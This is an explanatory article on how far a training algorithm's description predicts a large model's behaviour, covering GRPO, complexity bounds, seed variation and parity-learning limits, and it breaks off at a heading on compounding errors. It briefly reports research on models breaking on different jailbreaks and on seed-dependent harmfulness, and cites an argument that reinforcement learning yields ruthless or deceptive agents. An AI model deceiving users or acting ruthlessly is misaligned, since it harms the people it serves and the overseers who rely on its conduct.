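# What a training algorithm's description predicts about large trained models

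## What a training algorithm specifies

A training algorithm is a procedure for setting a machine-learning model's weights, which are the numbers inside it. A modern large language model (a program that assigns probabilities to text) has billions to trillions of weights. Engineers set them by writing a program that starts from some initial values, runs the model on data, measures how far the output falls short, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the shortfall. The trained model uses the weights from the end of this run.

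A program that trains a language model can be short. On 12 February 2026 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy published microgpt, a single Python file of about 200 lines that trains and runs a small language model without outside libraries. According to *MicroGPT demystifying LLMs*, it has 4,192 weights, against hundreds of billions in commercial models, but the core loop is the same. Karpathy's opening comment, quoted in *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026), reads: "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." That is a fair claim about the algorithm, but it is much less clear what a reader can predict from the 200 lines about a model trained in a run billions of times larger, such as whether it can prove theorems or will deceive its users. Several arguments on opposing sides of AI safety debates rest on assumptions about this.

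### Loss and gradient descent

A loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on some data. It depends on the weights, which the symbol $\theta$ stands for collectively. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L(\theta)$, is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope:

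$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Each step normally uses a small random batch of the data, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026), which formulates the subject for mathematicians, describes this method as the typical way to minimise every objective discussed below. When the objective is a reward to maximise instead of a loss to minimise, the minus sign becomes a plus. In both cases, the rule uses only the slopes at the current weights to give the direction of the next small change, and it does not describe the finished model.

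### The next-token loss

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next one. For a document with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the next-token loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A token adds nothing to the sum if the model gave it probability 1, and a lot if the model gave it a very low probability. Microgpt, for example, chooses among 27 tokens, so random guessing gives a loss of $-\log(1/27)$, or about 3.3 per token. Karpathy reports, in a passage quoted by a commenter under b44's post *Microgpt is a GPT you can visualize in the browser*, that 1,000 training steps bring the loss down to about 2.37. At that loss, the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens is roughly 1 in 11.

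Lowering this loss brings the model's distribution of text closer to that of real text. Baptista and colleagues show that the loss differs only by a constant from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the family of models includes one that gives the true next-token probabilities, those probabilities minimize the loss. For example, if 70% of documents follow a certain question with one answer and 30% with another, the loss is lowest for a model that gives the two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Which answer is correct affects the loss only through what people wrote.

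### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning works from scores. The model receives a prompt $x$ and produces an output $y$, and a person, a second model or an automatic check assigns that output a reward $R$. In this setting researchers call the model a policy, $\pi_\theta$, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. The objective $J(\theta)$ is the expected reward, and its gradient is

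$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the short derivation. Expected reward is the sum, over all possible outputs, of each output's probability times its reward. Only the probabilities depend on the weights. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so the slope of the sum is an average over the model's own outputs, which a program can estimate by sampling. The factor $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which the weights must move to make output $y$ more likely, and the reward only multiplies it. The reward doesn't need a slope of its own, so it can come from a unit test or an answer key.

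Gradient estimates from a few samples are noisy. Programmers reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline, typically an estimate of the average reward, from each output's reward. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled output leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The reward minus the baseline is called the output's advantage.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from a group of $G$ answers to the same question. The advantage of answer $i$ is

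$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The earlier standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needed a second large model to estimate the baseline, and GRPO saves that memory. The full GRPO objective has two restraints. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move an output's probability far in one round of updates, and a penalty based on KL divergence holds the policy near a reference model. The second restraint has become optional: *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) both leave it out, the former in order to encourage exploration.

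### One update by hand

For example, suppose a policy can give only two answers to one question, A (right, reward 1) and B (wrong, reward 0). It has one weight for each answer, and the probability of A is $e^{w_A}/(e^{w_A}+e^{w_B})$. The weights start at $w_A = 0$ and $w_B = 1.386$, so the policy initially gives A 20% of the time and B 80%.

If one of four sampled answers is A and the other three are B, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The advantage is 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 for the A answer and −0.25/0.433 = −0.58 for each B answer.

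Raising $w_A$ increases $\log p_A$ at a rate of 0.8 and decreases $\log p_B$ at a rate of 0.2; the signs are reversed for $w_B$. Averaged over the four samples, the gradient is (1.73 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.58 × 0.2)/4 = 0.43 for $w_A$ and −0.43 for $w_B$. With a learning rate of 1, the new weights are $w_A$ = 0.43 and $w_B$ = 0.95, and the probability of A rises from 0.20 to 0.37. Clipping has no effect on the first step of a round. The table compares this step with other single steps from the same starting point.

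| Update, learning rate 1 | Change in $w_A$ | Change in $w_B$ | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one right answer in four | +0.43 | −0.43 | 0.37 |
| Policy gradient without a baseline, same four answers | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0.27 |
| GRPO, four wrong answers | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Next-token loss, document containing A | +0.80 | −0.80 | 0.55 |
| Next-token loss, document containing B | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0.14 |

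If all four answers are wrong, the policy doesn't change, because every reward equals the group mean. At these odds, that happens 41% of the time. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. The next-token loss, by contrast, moves the policy towards A whether or not the policy produces A, because someone else supplied the text. Baptista and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms, writing that only the reinforcement-learning objective requires sampling from the model during training.

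Repeated GRPO updates push the probability of A towards 1, whereas training on the next-token loss pushes it towards the share of documents that contain A.

One right answer in a group of sixteen would have an advantage of 3.87, more than twice the figure for one in four, because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks when nearly all answers score alike. Lambert describes this as a bias towards questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Some researchers skip the division for that reason, but this weakens the signal from hard questions that the model has only just begun to solve.

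### From description to recipe

Developers apply these procedures in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses the next-token loss on a large body of text. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount at 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens, which laboratories filter from 10 to 20 times as much. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

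All training after the base model is post-training. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss but trains on chosen examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) collects human comparisons between pairs of answers, trains a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and then uses that model's scores as the reward for a policy gradient. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as a known answer in mathematics or a set of tests for code. The order and number of stages vary. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which made GRPO popular, describes fine-tuning on thousands of example conversations, then reinforcement learning, then fine-tuning on selected outputs and other data, then more reinforcement learning.

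An algorithm description consists of the objective, the update rule and the source of the feedback. It fits on a page, as the formulas above do. The training recipe is much larger because it also includes the data, the architecture, the starting weights, the settings and the amount of computation.

The most obvious thing a training algorithm's description leaves out is the data. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use the same formula but produce models that behave quite differently, and Lambert calls data the largest factor in the success of RLHF. The description also leaves out the architecture, which is the form of the function that turns weights and input into probabilities. Most language models use the transformer, but the next-token loss applies equally to other architectures.

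Training changes an existing model, so the result depends on the starting weights. DeepSeek ran GRPO on its base model without fine-tuning it first. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. GRPO's advantage formula gives no reason to expect language mixing, which DeepSeek attributes to the base model having been trained on several languages, mainly English and Chinese.

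Settings can decide whether a method works at all. Direct Preference Optimization, a way of training on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, appeared in May 2023 but led to no influential models for some months. Lambert (2025) recounts in an earlier edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the breakthrough models all depended on finding a lower learning rate. Finally, the difference between microgpt and a commercial system is scale.

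### Learning from reward, learning a model, and planning

Writers on AI risk often discuss reinforcement learning and planning together, but an argument about one need not apply to the other. In model-free reinforcement learning, the algorithm adjusts the policy from rewards alone and has no component that predicts the results of an action. The policy gradient and GRPO, as written above, are model-free.

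Model-based reinforcement learning adds a component that learns to predict how the environment responds to the system's actions. The system uses these predictions to improve its policy or to choose actions. ("Model" here means a model of the environment, not the whole trained network.) In planning by search, the program decides what to do by working through possible sequences of actions, scoring where each leads, and taking the first step of the best one. This does not have to involve learning. A traditional chess program searches with rules and a scoring function that its programmers wrote.

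Arguments that a planner will find unexpected routes to a high score rely on its search, which examines routes that nobody tried in training. The policy gradient has no such search and reinforces outputs that the policy has already sampled. But the trained model might still plan, because its weights might come to carry out something like planning if that earned reward or helped to predict text. The next-token formula is also compatible with the trained model either having or lacking a model of the world. On an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, the guest maintained that mimicking what people say does not build a model of the world at all, while the host thought that nobody could imitate trillions of tokens without one.

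### Bounds, tendencies and particular behaviours

The strongest prediction a training algorithm's description can support is a bound, a claim that a model trained this way cannot do X. It is also the easiest to refute, since one counterexample is enough. A bound is guaranteed to hold only if its assumptions do. In the toy case, four wrong answers to a question guarantee that the policy does not improve on that question. That guarantee no longer holds in a real network, because the same weights are used for many questions and success on others may raise the chance of a right answer on this one.

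A tendency is a claim that a kind of training will make a model more likely to do X. For example, GRPO's formula implies that training will make rewarded answers more common on the training questions. Predicting the same tendency in new situations requires a further assumption about how the network generalises, which is not part of the formula. Testing the prediction requires many runs or many models, and a single exception is weak evidence against it.

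To predict that a particular model will do X in a particular situation, a forecaster needs its weights, measurements of the model, or at least experience with closely related models. Even someone who knew both weights exactly after the update worked out above could give only odds of 37 to 63 on the next answer. Arguments about AI often move from a general tendency to a particular behaviour, and they usually have the weakest evidence for that step.

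There are roughly three views on how much a training algorithm's description predicts about the trained model. One is that the kind of algorithm predicts the kind of agent. Byrnes (2026), in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, expects reinforcement learning and planning to produce ruthless agents, but largely exempts today's language models, arguing that they mostly imitate people. Others give more weight to data and generalisation, including Alex Turner, who argues that reward shapes a model's habits without necessarily becoming its goal. A third view is that nobody can tell in advance what a large training run will produce, and that this ignorance is itself the danger. A mathematical description of the algorithm does not settle the disagreement. Baptista and colleagues write out the whole procedure, from tokens to the reinforcement-learning objective, and still leave the accuracy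 and robustness of the resulting models as questions for future work.

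## Why one algorithm can produce different models

Kolmogorov complexity is one way to compare a page of code with a finished model. The Kolmogorov complexity of a file $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ and then stops. A file of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. The shortest program that prints a record of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the record.

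Running a program cannot add much complexity to its input. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard inequality for a program $f$ and an input $x$:

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$$

The constant $c$ doesn't depend on $x$. The inequality holds because anyone who has the program and its input can reproduce the output. Training is also a program. Its inputs are the data and a random seed, which is a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Therefore

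$$K(\text{weights}) \le K(\text{code}) + K(\text{data}) + K(\text{seed}) + c$$

"Data" here includes the rewards in reinforcement learning, even if each one carries only a few bits of information. In post-training, the base model's weights are also an input.

### Putting sizes on the argument

A training script of 500 lines, at 40 characters a line, takes up about 20 kilobytes. Lambert puts a trillion tokens of text at 3 to 5 terabytes, so a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, which is within the usual range for pretraining, takes up 45 to 75 terabytes, or two to four billion times as much as the script. The seed is usually a few bytes. Compression would make the corpus several times smaller, and the libraries that the script calls might add a gigabyte of code, but the corpus would still be thousands of times larger than the code. A model with 405 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 810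 gigabytes. If those weights hold more than a few gigabytes of information, nearly all of it came from the data, including specifics such as names and dates.

An algorithm with a short description can still matter, because the inequality counts bits without regard to their effect. Changing the minus sign in the gradient-descent rule to a plus alters one character of the script and produces a model that gets worse at predicting text. Replacing the next-token loss with GRPO takes a few lines and, in the earlier example with two possible answers, changes the result of training. That example also showed that a short rule can set a bound. For safety, the few bits that determine whether training rewards correct answers or merely convincing ones may matter more than several terabytes of text.

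### Structure that comes from computation

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself without any human games, is an awkward case for the length argument. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so the weights they produce must have low Kolmogorov complexity. Yet the weights fill megabytes, and AlphaZero plays better than any human. Finzi and colleagues conclude that Kolmogorov complexity is the wrong measure of what such a system has learned, because it places no limit on running time. The short program that produces AlphaZero's weights takes thousands of hours to run on specialised chips, and someone who has it but can't run it doesn't know how the result will play.

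Some specifics can come from computation instead of data. The relative value of a knight and a bishop follows from the rules of chess, so enough computation can find it. But a model can learn a politician's name only from data, because the name does not follow from any short program.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that does limit running time. For some data $X$, they consider only programs $P$ that assign probabilities to the data and finish within $T$ steps, and take the one that minimises

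$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the expected number of bits needed to write out the data with the program's help. When the sum of the two is at its minimum, the first term is the data's epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity") and the second is its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures how much structure an observer with limited computation can usefully extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer. Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, while a string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either.

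Their clearest demonstration uses elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells with values of 0 or 1, and at every step a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Rule 15 sets each cell to the opposite of its left neighbour, so after 48 steps the row is the starting row shifted along, and the models learned this quickly. They made no progress on rule 30. They improved slowly on rule 54 but kept improving with more computation, and the estimated epiplexity was high. Eight bits are enough to specify any of the 256 possible rules, so the three descriptions are equally short. Anyone can work out rule 15's behaviour by hand, but people know how rules 30 and 54 behave largely because they have run them.

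The amount of computation can also affect what kind of solution a model learns. In another experiment with rule 54, one model had to give the final row directly, while a second could write out the rows in between. With little computation, the direct model did better, apparently by learning a growing collection of shortcuts based on the patterns that travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Past a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step model suddenly overtook the direct one, probably because it had learned the short rule itself and could apply it many times. The estimated epiplexity fell abruptly at the same point.

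A model can also learn procedures that are not part of the process that generated its data. Finzi and colleagues wrote a program that creates a random table of transition probabilities for eight symbols, hides part of the table, and prints the rest followed by 512 symbols sampled from the full table. The program only samples, but models trained on its output learned to use the visible part of the table and to estimate the hidden part from the symbols so far, since this improved their predictions.

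The simplest way to estimate epiplexity uses the loss curve of a training run. At each step, the researcher records how much worse the current model predicts the new data than the final model does, then adds up the differences. If the loss fell in a straight line from 10 bits per token to 4 over a million tokens, the model would have absorbed about 3 million bits, or 375 kilobytes. Finzi and colleagues call this method a heuristic. Their more rigorous method trains a second model on text sampled from the first, but it typically takes two to ten times as long and gives estimates several times smaller.

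A comparison of web text, chess games and small images using the rigorous method found that text had the most epiplexity and images the least. Over 99% of the information in the images was random. Epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information in all three, so the terabytes in the length argument are a large overestimate of what a model learns from its corpus.

Epiplexity is not much help in forecasting a model's behaviour. It measures how much structure a model has extracted but not which structure, and estimating it requires loss curves from training runs or scaling laws fitted to such curves. The theory also does not yet account for the fast growth in epiplexity that Finzi and colleagues see in some natural data. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they prove only that there are data whose epiplexity grows at least with the logarithm of their length, which is far slower.

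### Changing one ingredient

Some experiments change one part of the training setup and keep nearly everything else fixed. In an early and influential one, Zhang and colleagues (2017) changed the labels. They showed that a network and optimiser that learn to classify correctly labelled images can also fit images with random labels. The network can fit random labels only by memorising them, because they contain no pattern that carries over to new images. The loss and the update rule are the same in both cases, so they can't explain on their own why a network trained on correct labels does well on new images.

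Finzi and colleagues trained one model on records of chess games that gave the moves followed by the final position, and another on the same games with the final position first. Both versions contain the same information, but working out the moves from the final position is harder than the reverse. After fine-tuning, the two models did equally well on chess puzzles, but the one that had seen the position first was significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead.

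Other early work changed only the seed. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy and colleagues found that copies of the language model BERT with the same fine-tuning generalised differently to sentences unlike those in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues (2022) called the general problem underspecification. Many different models can do equally well on the training task, and the recipe does not determine which one a run will produce. Models from runs that differ only in seed can have nearly the same accuracy but differ in their individual predictions and on measures of bias.

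These results are historical, and the models were small by current standards. More recently, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) analysed 50 language-model pretraining runs, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but two of the ten models with 410 million weights were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their loss during training. Agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each question has four options and the answers are evenly spread, two runs give the same answer to about five questions in eight. Seed variation may also account for some abilities that seem to appear suddenly with scale.

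Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the same family of models and measured the KL divergence between runs. The runs first converged as they learned how common each word is. They diverged when they began to use context, even though each run's loss kept falling. Larger models later slowly converged again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Runs agreed more on frequent words and grammatical words such as determiners than on rare words, nouns and verbs. Greater scale might remove much of this variation, but models of 410 million weights are too small to show whether it does.

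Average scores also vary little between runs of somewhat larger models. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports three runs of a model with 1.6 billion weights. The runs shared the first nine tenths of training and used separate sets of text for the last tenth. Their average scores were 55.5, 55.6 and 55.7, though this is a weak test because the runs shared so much of their training.

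Two studies looked at a short extra stage of training on artificial data, such as strings of nested brackets, before ordinary pretraining. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average score without the extra stage varied by only 0.5 points across three seeds, but the stage's measured effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports three runs of each set-up, and some set-ups gained from the extra stage in one run but lost in another. A recipe therefore seems to predict average performance fairly well, but a single run can mislead about smaller effects.

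Safety-relevant behaviour varies too. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a Llama model with a billion weights had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 after the same fine-tuning, depending on the seed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared the refusal patterns of 150 models of that size. The average correlation was 0.984 between models that shared a pretraining run, 0.811 between those that shared only their pretraining data, and 0.779 between those that shared neither.

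The seed is a few bytes long and each of these models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the size of a training input is a poor guide to how much it influences a particular behaviour. The datasets differed in source and filtering but were all similar pretraining corpora, and a bigger change in the data would presumably have had a larger effect.

Even the seed does not fully determine the outcome. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original seed, the new model resembled the old one only slightly more than a model with a different seed did. Graphics processors do not always do the arithmetic in exactly the same way, and small differences can grow over a long run. The length argument holds for deterministic training, so for a real run the right-hand side of the inequality must also include the bits from this hardware noise.

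Evidence from larger models is scarce because repeated runs are expensive. Chang and colleagues mention ten models with 7 billion weights, each of which took about 15,000 hours of processor time. Researchers know little about how much two runs of a model with hundreds of billions of weights would differ.

### Simple functions and similar representations

Trained models may still be more predictable than the length argument implies. Many functions fit any given training set, and Mingard and colleagues argue that gradient training favours the simple ones. One explanation is that many more settings of the weights represent a given simple function than a given complicated one, so training from random weights is more likely to arrive at a simple function. This would help explain why networks that can memorise random labels still learn real patterns when the data contains them.

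If that is right, someone who knew the data could predict quite a lot about a model before training it. But several simple rules often fit the data and differ on new cases, and then a preference for simplicity doesn't determine which one the model learns. Simplicity also depends on the available computation. In the experiment with rule 54, only a model with enough computation to apply the rule step by step could use the shortest solution.

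Comparisons between models built by different people also support predictability. Each layer of a network represents an input as a list of numbers, and two networks have similar representations if they arrange the same inputs in similar ways. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model handles images and the other text. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) connects this to Occam's razor, suggesting that good models end up alike because they all tend towards simple, structured solutions. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that there is no consensus on exactly what the models are converging on.

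Part of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger models get higher similarity scores even if their representations are unrelated. First, centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of overall similarity, gives unrelated representations a higher score when they have more dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Second, researchers tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which is more likely to be high by chance when there are more pairs to choose from. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

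To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model so that they no longer matched those of the other, recalculated the scores (including the maximum over layers), and used the results as a baseline. After this correction, the trend towards overall similarity largely disappeared. The models still agreed to a significant degree on which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours, though not on how far apart they are. With 1,000 inputs and ten neighbours each, the agreement on nearest neighbours expected by chance is about 1%.

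In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that correcting for a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend, so they regard overall convergence as an open question. They also find that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of similarity appear reliably across independent runs. This is some evidence that an algorithm's description predicts more than the length argument implies.

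Other similarities come from the architecture or the data. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), networks with random weights had a CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Given the correction above, these raw scores are hard to interpret, but they show that a high score need not reflect anything the models have learned. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of four models robustly grouped concepts related by topic, but only one did so for true synonyms that look different on the page. This result is more consistent with similarity based on which words occur together in the training text than with a shared understanding of meaning.

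Even if Huh and colleagues are right, convergence would be an odd argument for predicting models from their algorithms. They expect it to hold across different objectives and architectures, so a model's capability and what it has learned about would be more informative than how it was trained. Models with similar representations can also behave differently. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the linguistic information in their models' representations was much the same across seeds, but the models often answered the same question differently.

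## Limits derived from gradient training and next-word prediction

Some researchers have tried to predict what a model will be unable to do from how it was trained, without running it. There is now enough evidence to judge three of these attempts. The first is a proof that gradient training cannot, in practice, learn a certain simple kind of function from questions and answers alone. The proof holds, but only under narrow conditions. The second is a popular argument that language models must fail at long tasks because their errors multiply, which measurements have contradicted. The third is a prediction that models will do worse when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, and tests have supported it.

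### Learning a hidden parity

The parity of some bits is whether they contain an odd or even number of 1s. In the hidden-parity problem, someone secretly picks a subset of the positions in a string of $d$ bits. The learner sees random strings, each with the parity of the bits in the secret positions, and has to predict the parity for new strings. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah proved in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) that the gradient carries almost no information about which subset was picked, whatever network is used.

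The problem is hard because a nearly correct guess does no better than chance. Suppose that strings have three bits and the secret positions are the first and third. A learner that uses all three positions has made only one mistake, but it gives the right answer on exactly four of the eight strings, those with a 0 in the second position. Any two different sets of positions give the same answer on exactly half of all strings, so a learner that improves its guess a little at a time gets no sign that it is getting closer.

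The same fact appears in the gradient. Write $h(x)$ for the correct label of string $x$ (+1 for even, −1 for odd) and $p_w(x)$ for the network's output. With the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}(p_w(x)-h(x))^2$, the slope for a single weight $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial w} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_w(x)\frac{\partial p_w(x)}{\partial w}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[h(x)\frac{\partial p_w(x)}{\partial w}\right]$$

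Only the second term depends on the secret subset. That term is the average, over all strings, of the label times the slope of the output. With two bits there are four possible subsets, and the table gives the term for each, using made-up slopes for one weight.

| String | Slope of output | Label: no positions | Label: first | Label: second | Label: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.8 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
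| 01 | 0.4 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 10 | 0.6 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 11 | 0.2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average of label × slope | | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The squares of the four averages are 0.25, 0.01, 0.04 and 0, which add up to 0.30. The mean of the squared slopes is also 0.30. The two are always equal, for any slopes and any number of bits, because different parities are uncorrelated with each other. The signal about the target therefore has a fixed total size, and all the possible subsets share it. Two bits give four subsets, but $d$ bits give $2^d$. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state the result for all the weights together: if $G^2$ bounds the mean squared slope, the variance of the gradient across possible targets is at most

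$$\frac{G^2}{2^d}$$

With 30 bits and the same total of 0.30, the typical signal for one subset is about 0.00002. A learner would need roughly a billion random examples, about as many as there are subsets, to tell a signal of that size from chance.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of $10d$ units on parities of $d$ input bits. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as $d$ grew, and at around $d = 30$ the network did no better than chance after any reasonable training time. The network was large enough, since for each parity some setting of its weights computes it exactly. Gradient training doesn't find that setting, and a wider or deeper network would not help.

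The proof requires the subset to be secret and random. If everyone knows in advance that the target is the parity of all the bits, a suitable network can learn it. The difficulty comes from gradient methods rather than the problem itself. Each example is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, so a program that solves such equations can usually identify the subset from little more than $d$ examples.

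The formal impossibility result concerns a gradient method that receives the gradient averaged over all strings, up to a tiny error. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that this does not prove that stochastic gradient descent fails, because the right algorithm can reconstruct a parity from the gradients on individual examples. Stochastic gradient descent can learn parities efficiently if the starting weights are deliberately constructed for the task.

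The distribution of inputs matters as well. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the result to a much wider class of targets and to any regular network and loss, except when the inputs are carefully chosen. Parity needs this exception because, if most of the strings contain a single 1, the label of each such string shows whether the position of its 1 is in the subset. Attacks on learning with errors, a problem that underlies some modern encryption, already use inputs that make the gradient more informative.

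### Supplying the intermediate steps

The obstacle disappears if the training data include the intermediate steps. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) studied hidden subsets that contain half of the bits. For an 8-bit string with four secret positions, their training sequence gives the string, the parity of the first two secret bits, the parity of the other two, and then the answer. Longer strings need more levels, each combining pairs of results from the level before. A 32-bit string needs 14 intermediate results.

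Each step now depends on only two earlier items. A 32-bit string has 496 possible pairs of positions, compared with about 601 million possible subsets of 16. A signal shared among 496 candidates is large enough for gradient descent to follow.

Wies and colleagues proved that, with these steps, a simple recurrent network (one that reads a sequence item by item) learns the task in a number of updates that grows only polynomially in $d$. Without them, full gradient descent needs exponentially many. They also trained BERT-sized transformers on the same problem. At 32 bits, a transformer without the steps had learned nothing after more than two million updates, but one with the steps learned the task easily. In practice, accuracy typically stayed at chance for a long time and then quickly became almost perfect.

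With enough intermediate labels, the same kind of network can learn not only parity but any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of those functions cannot be learned by any polynomial-time algorithm from inputs and answers alone. However, the parity proof uses a number of intermediate labels proportional to $d$, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a few would be enough.

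During training the network sees the correct earlier steps, a practice called teacher forcing, but in use it has to rely on the steps it has generated. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) showed that a one-layer transformer trained on intermediate parities with teacher forcing can learn parity in a single gradient update. Without teacher forcing it can still learn efficiently if it uses extra data to check its intermediate steps for consistency. Both results assume that someone supplies the intermediate parities. A reward for the final answer alone does not supply them, so what reinforcement learning can discover is a separate question.

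For a language model, the two settings differ only in the training text. Training uses the same next-token loss and update rule whether the corpus contains questions followed by answers or worked solutions. The bound on parity applies only to the first corpus, so someone who has read only the training code can't apply even a proved limit on gradient training to a particular model.

### Fixed depth and written reasoning

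A related limit comes from the transformer architecture. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. A longer input increases the computation in each layer but doesn't add layers. Problems in which each step depends on the result of the previous one therefore become difficult as the number of steps grows.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this precise for transformers that do arithmetic with limited precision. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, a 2026 paper that reviews the results, gives their upper bound as first-order logic with majority quantifiers, which can express statements such as "most of the tokens are 1s". This logic corresponds to what constant-depth circuits can compute. If widely held conjectures in complexity theory are right, a transformer that must answer immediately cannot tell in general whether two points in a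 network are connected, however well it is trained.

Writing out the reasoning removes this limit too. Each token the model writes goes back into the first layer, so a 100-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens before answering can run up to 100,000 layers of computation in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the model gains little if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the model can simulate any finite-state machine (a device that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads). With polynomially many steps, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, under mild assumptions about the architecture. The same thing happened on a small scale in the rule 54 experiment, where the model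 that wrote out the intermediate rows eventually overtook the one that gave the last row directly.

These theorems concern what a network can compute with some setting of its weights, and they don't guarantee that training will find that setting. The parity experiment shows how large the gap between what a network can represent and what it can learn can be, since training failed there even though the network could represent the answer.

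Both limits are less general than they looked, because they mainly restrict models that answer at once. In 2022, Wies and colleagues described problems with several compounded steps as practically unlearnable even for the largest language models, citing a benchmark of multi-step questions on which DeepMind's Gopher scored 61% and people about 87%. That was a fair description of such models, but the same paper reports an earlier experiment in which training on written calculations raised accuracy at adding eight-digit numbers from about 35% to over 99%. Current reasoning models routinely write thousands of tokens before they answer, so neither theorem restricts them much.

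### Do errors compound?

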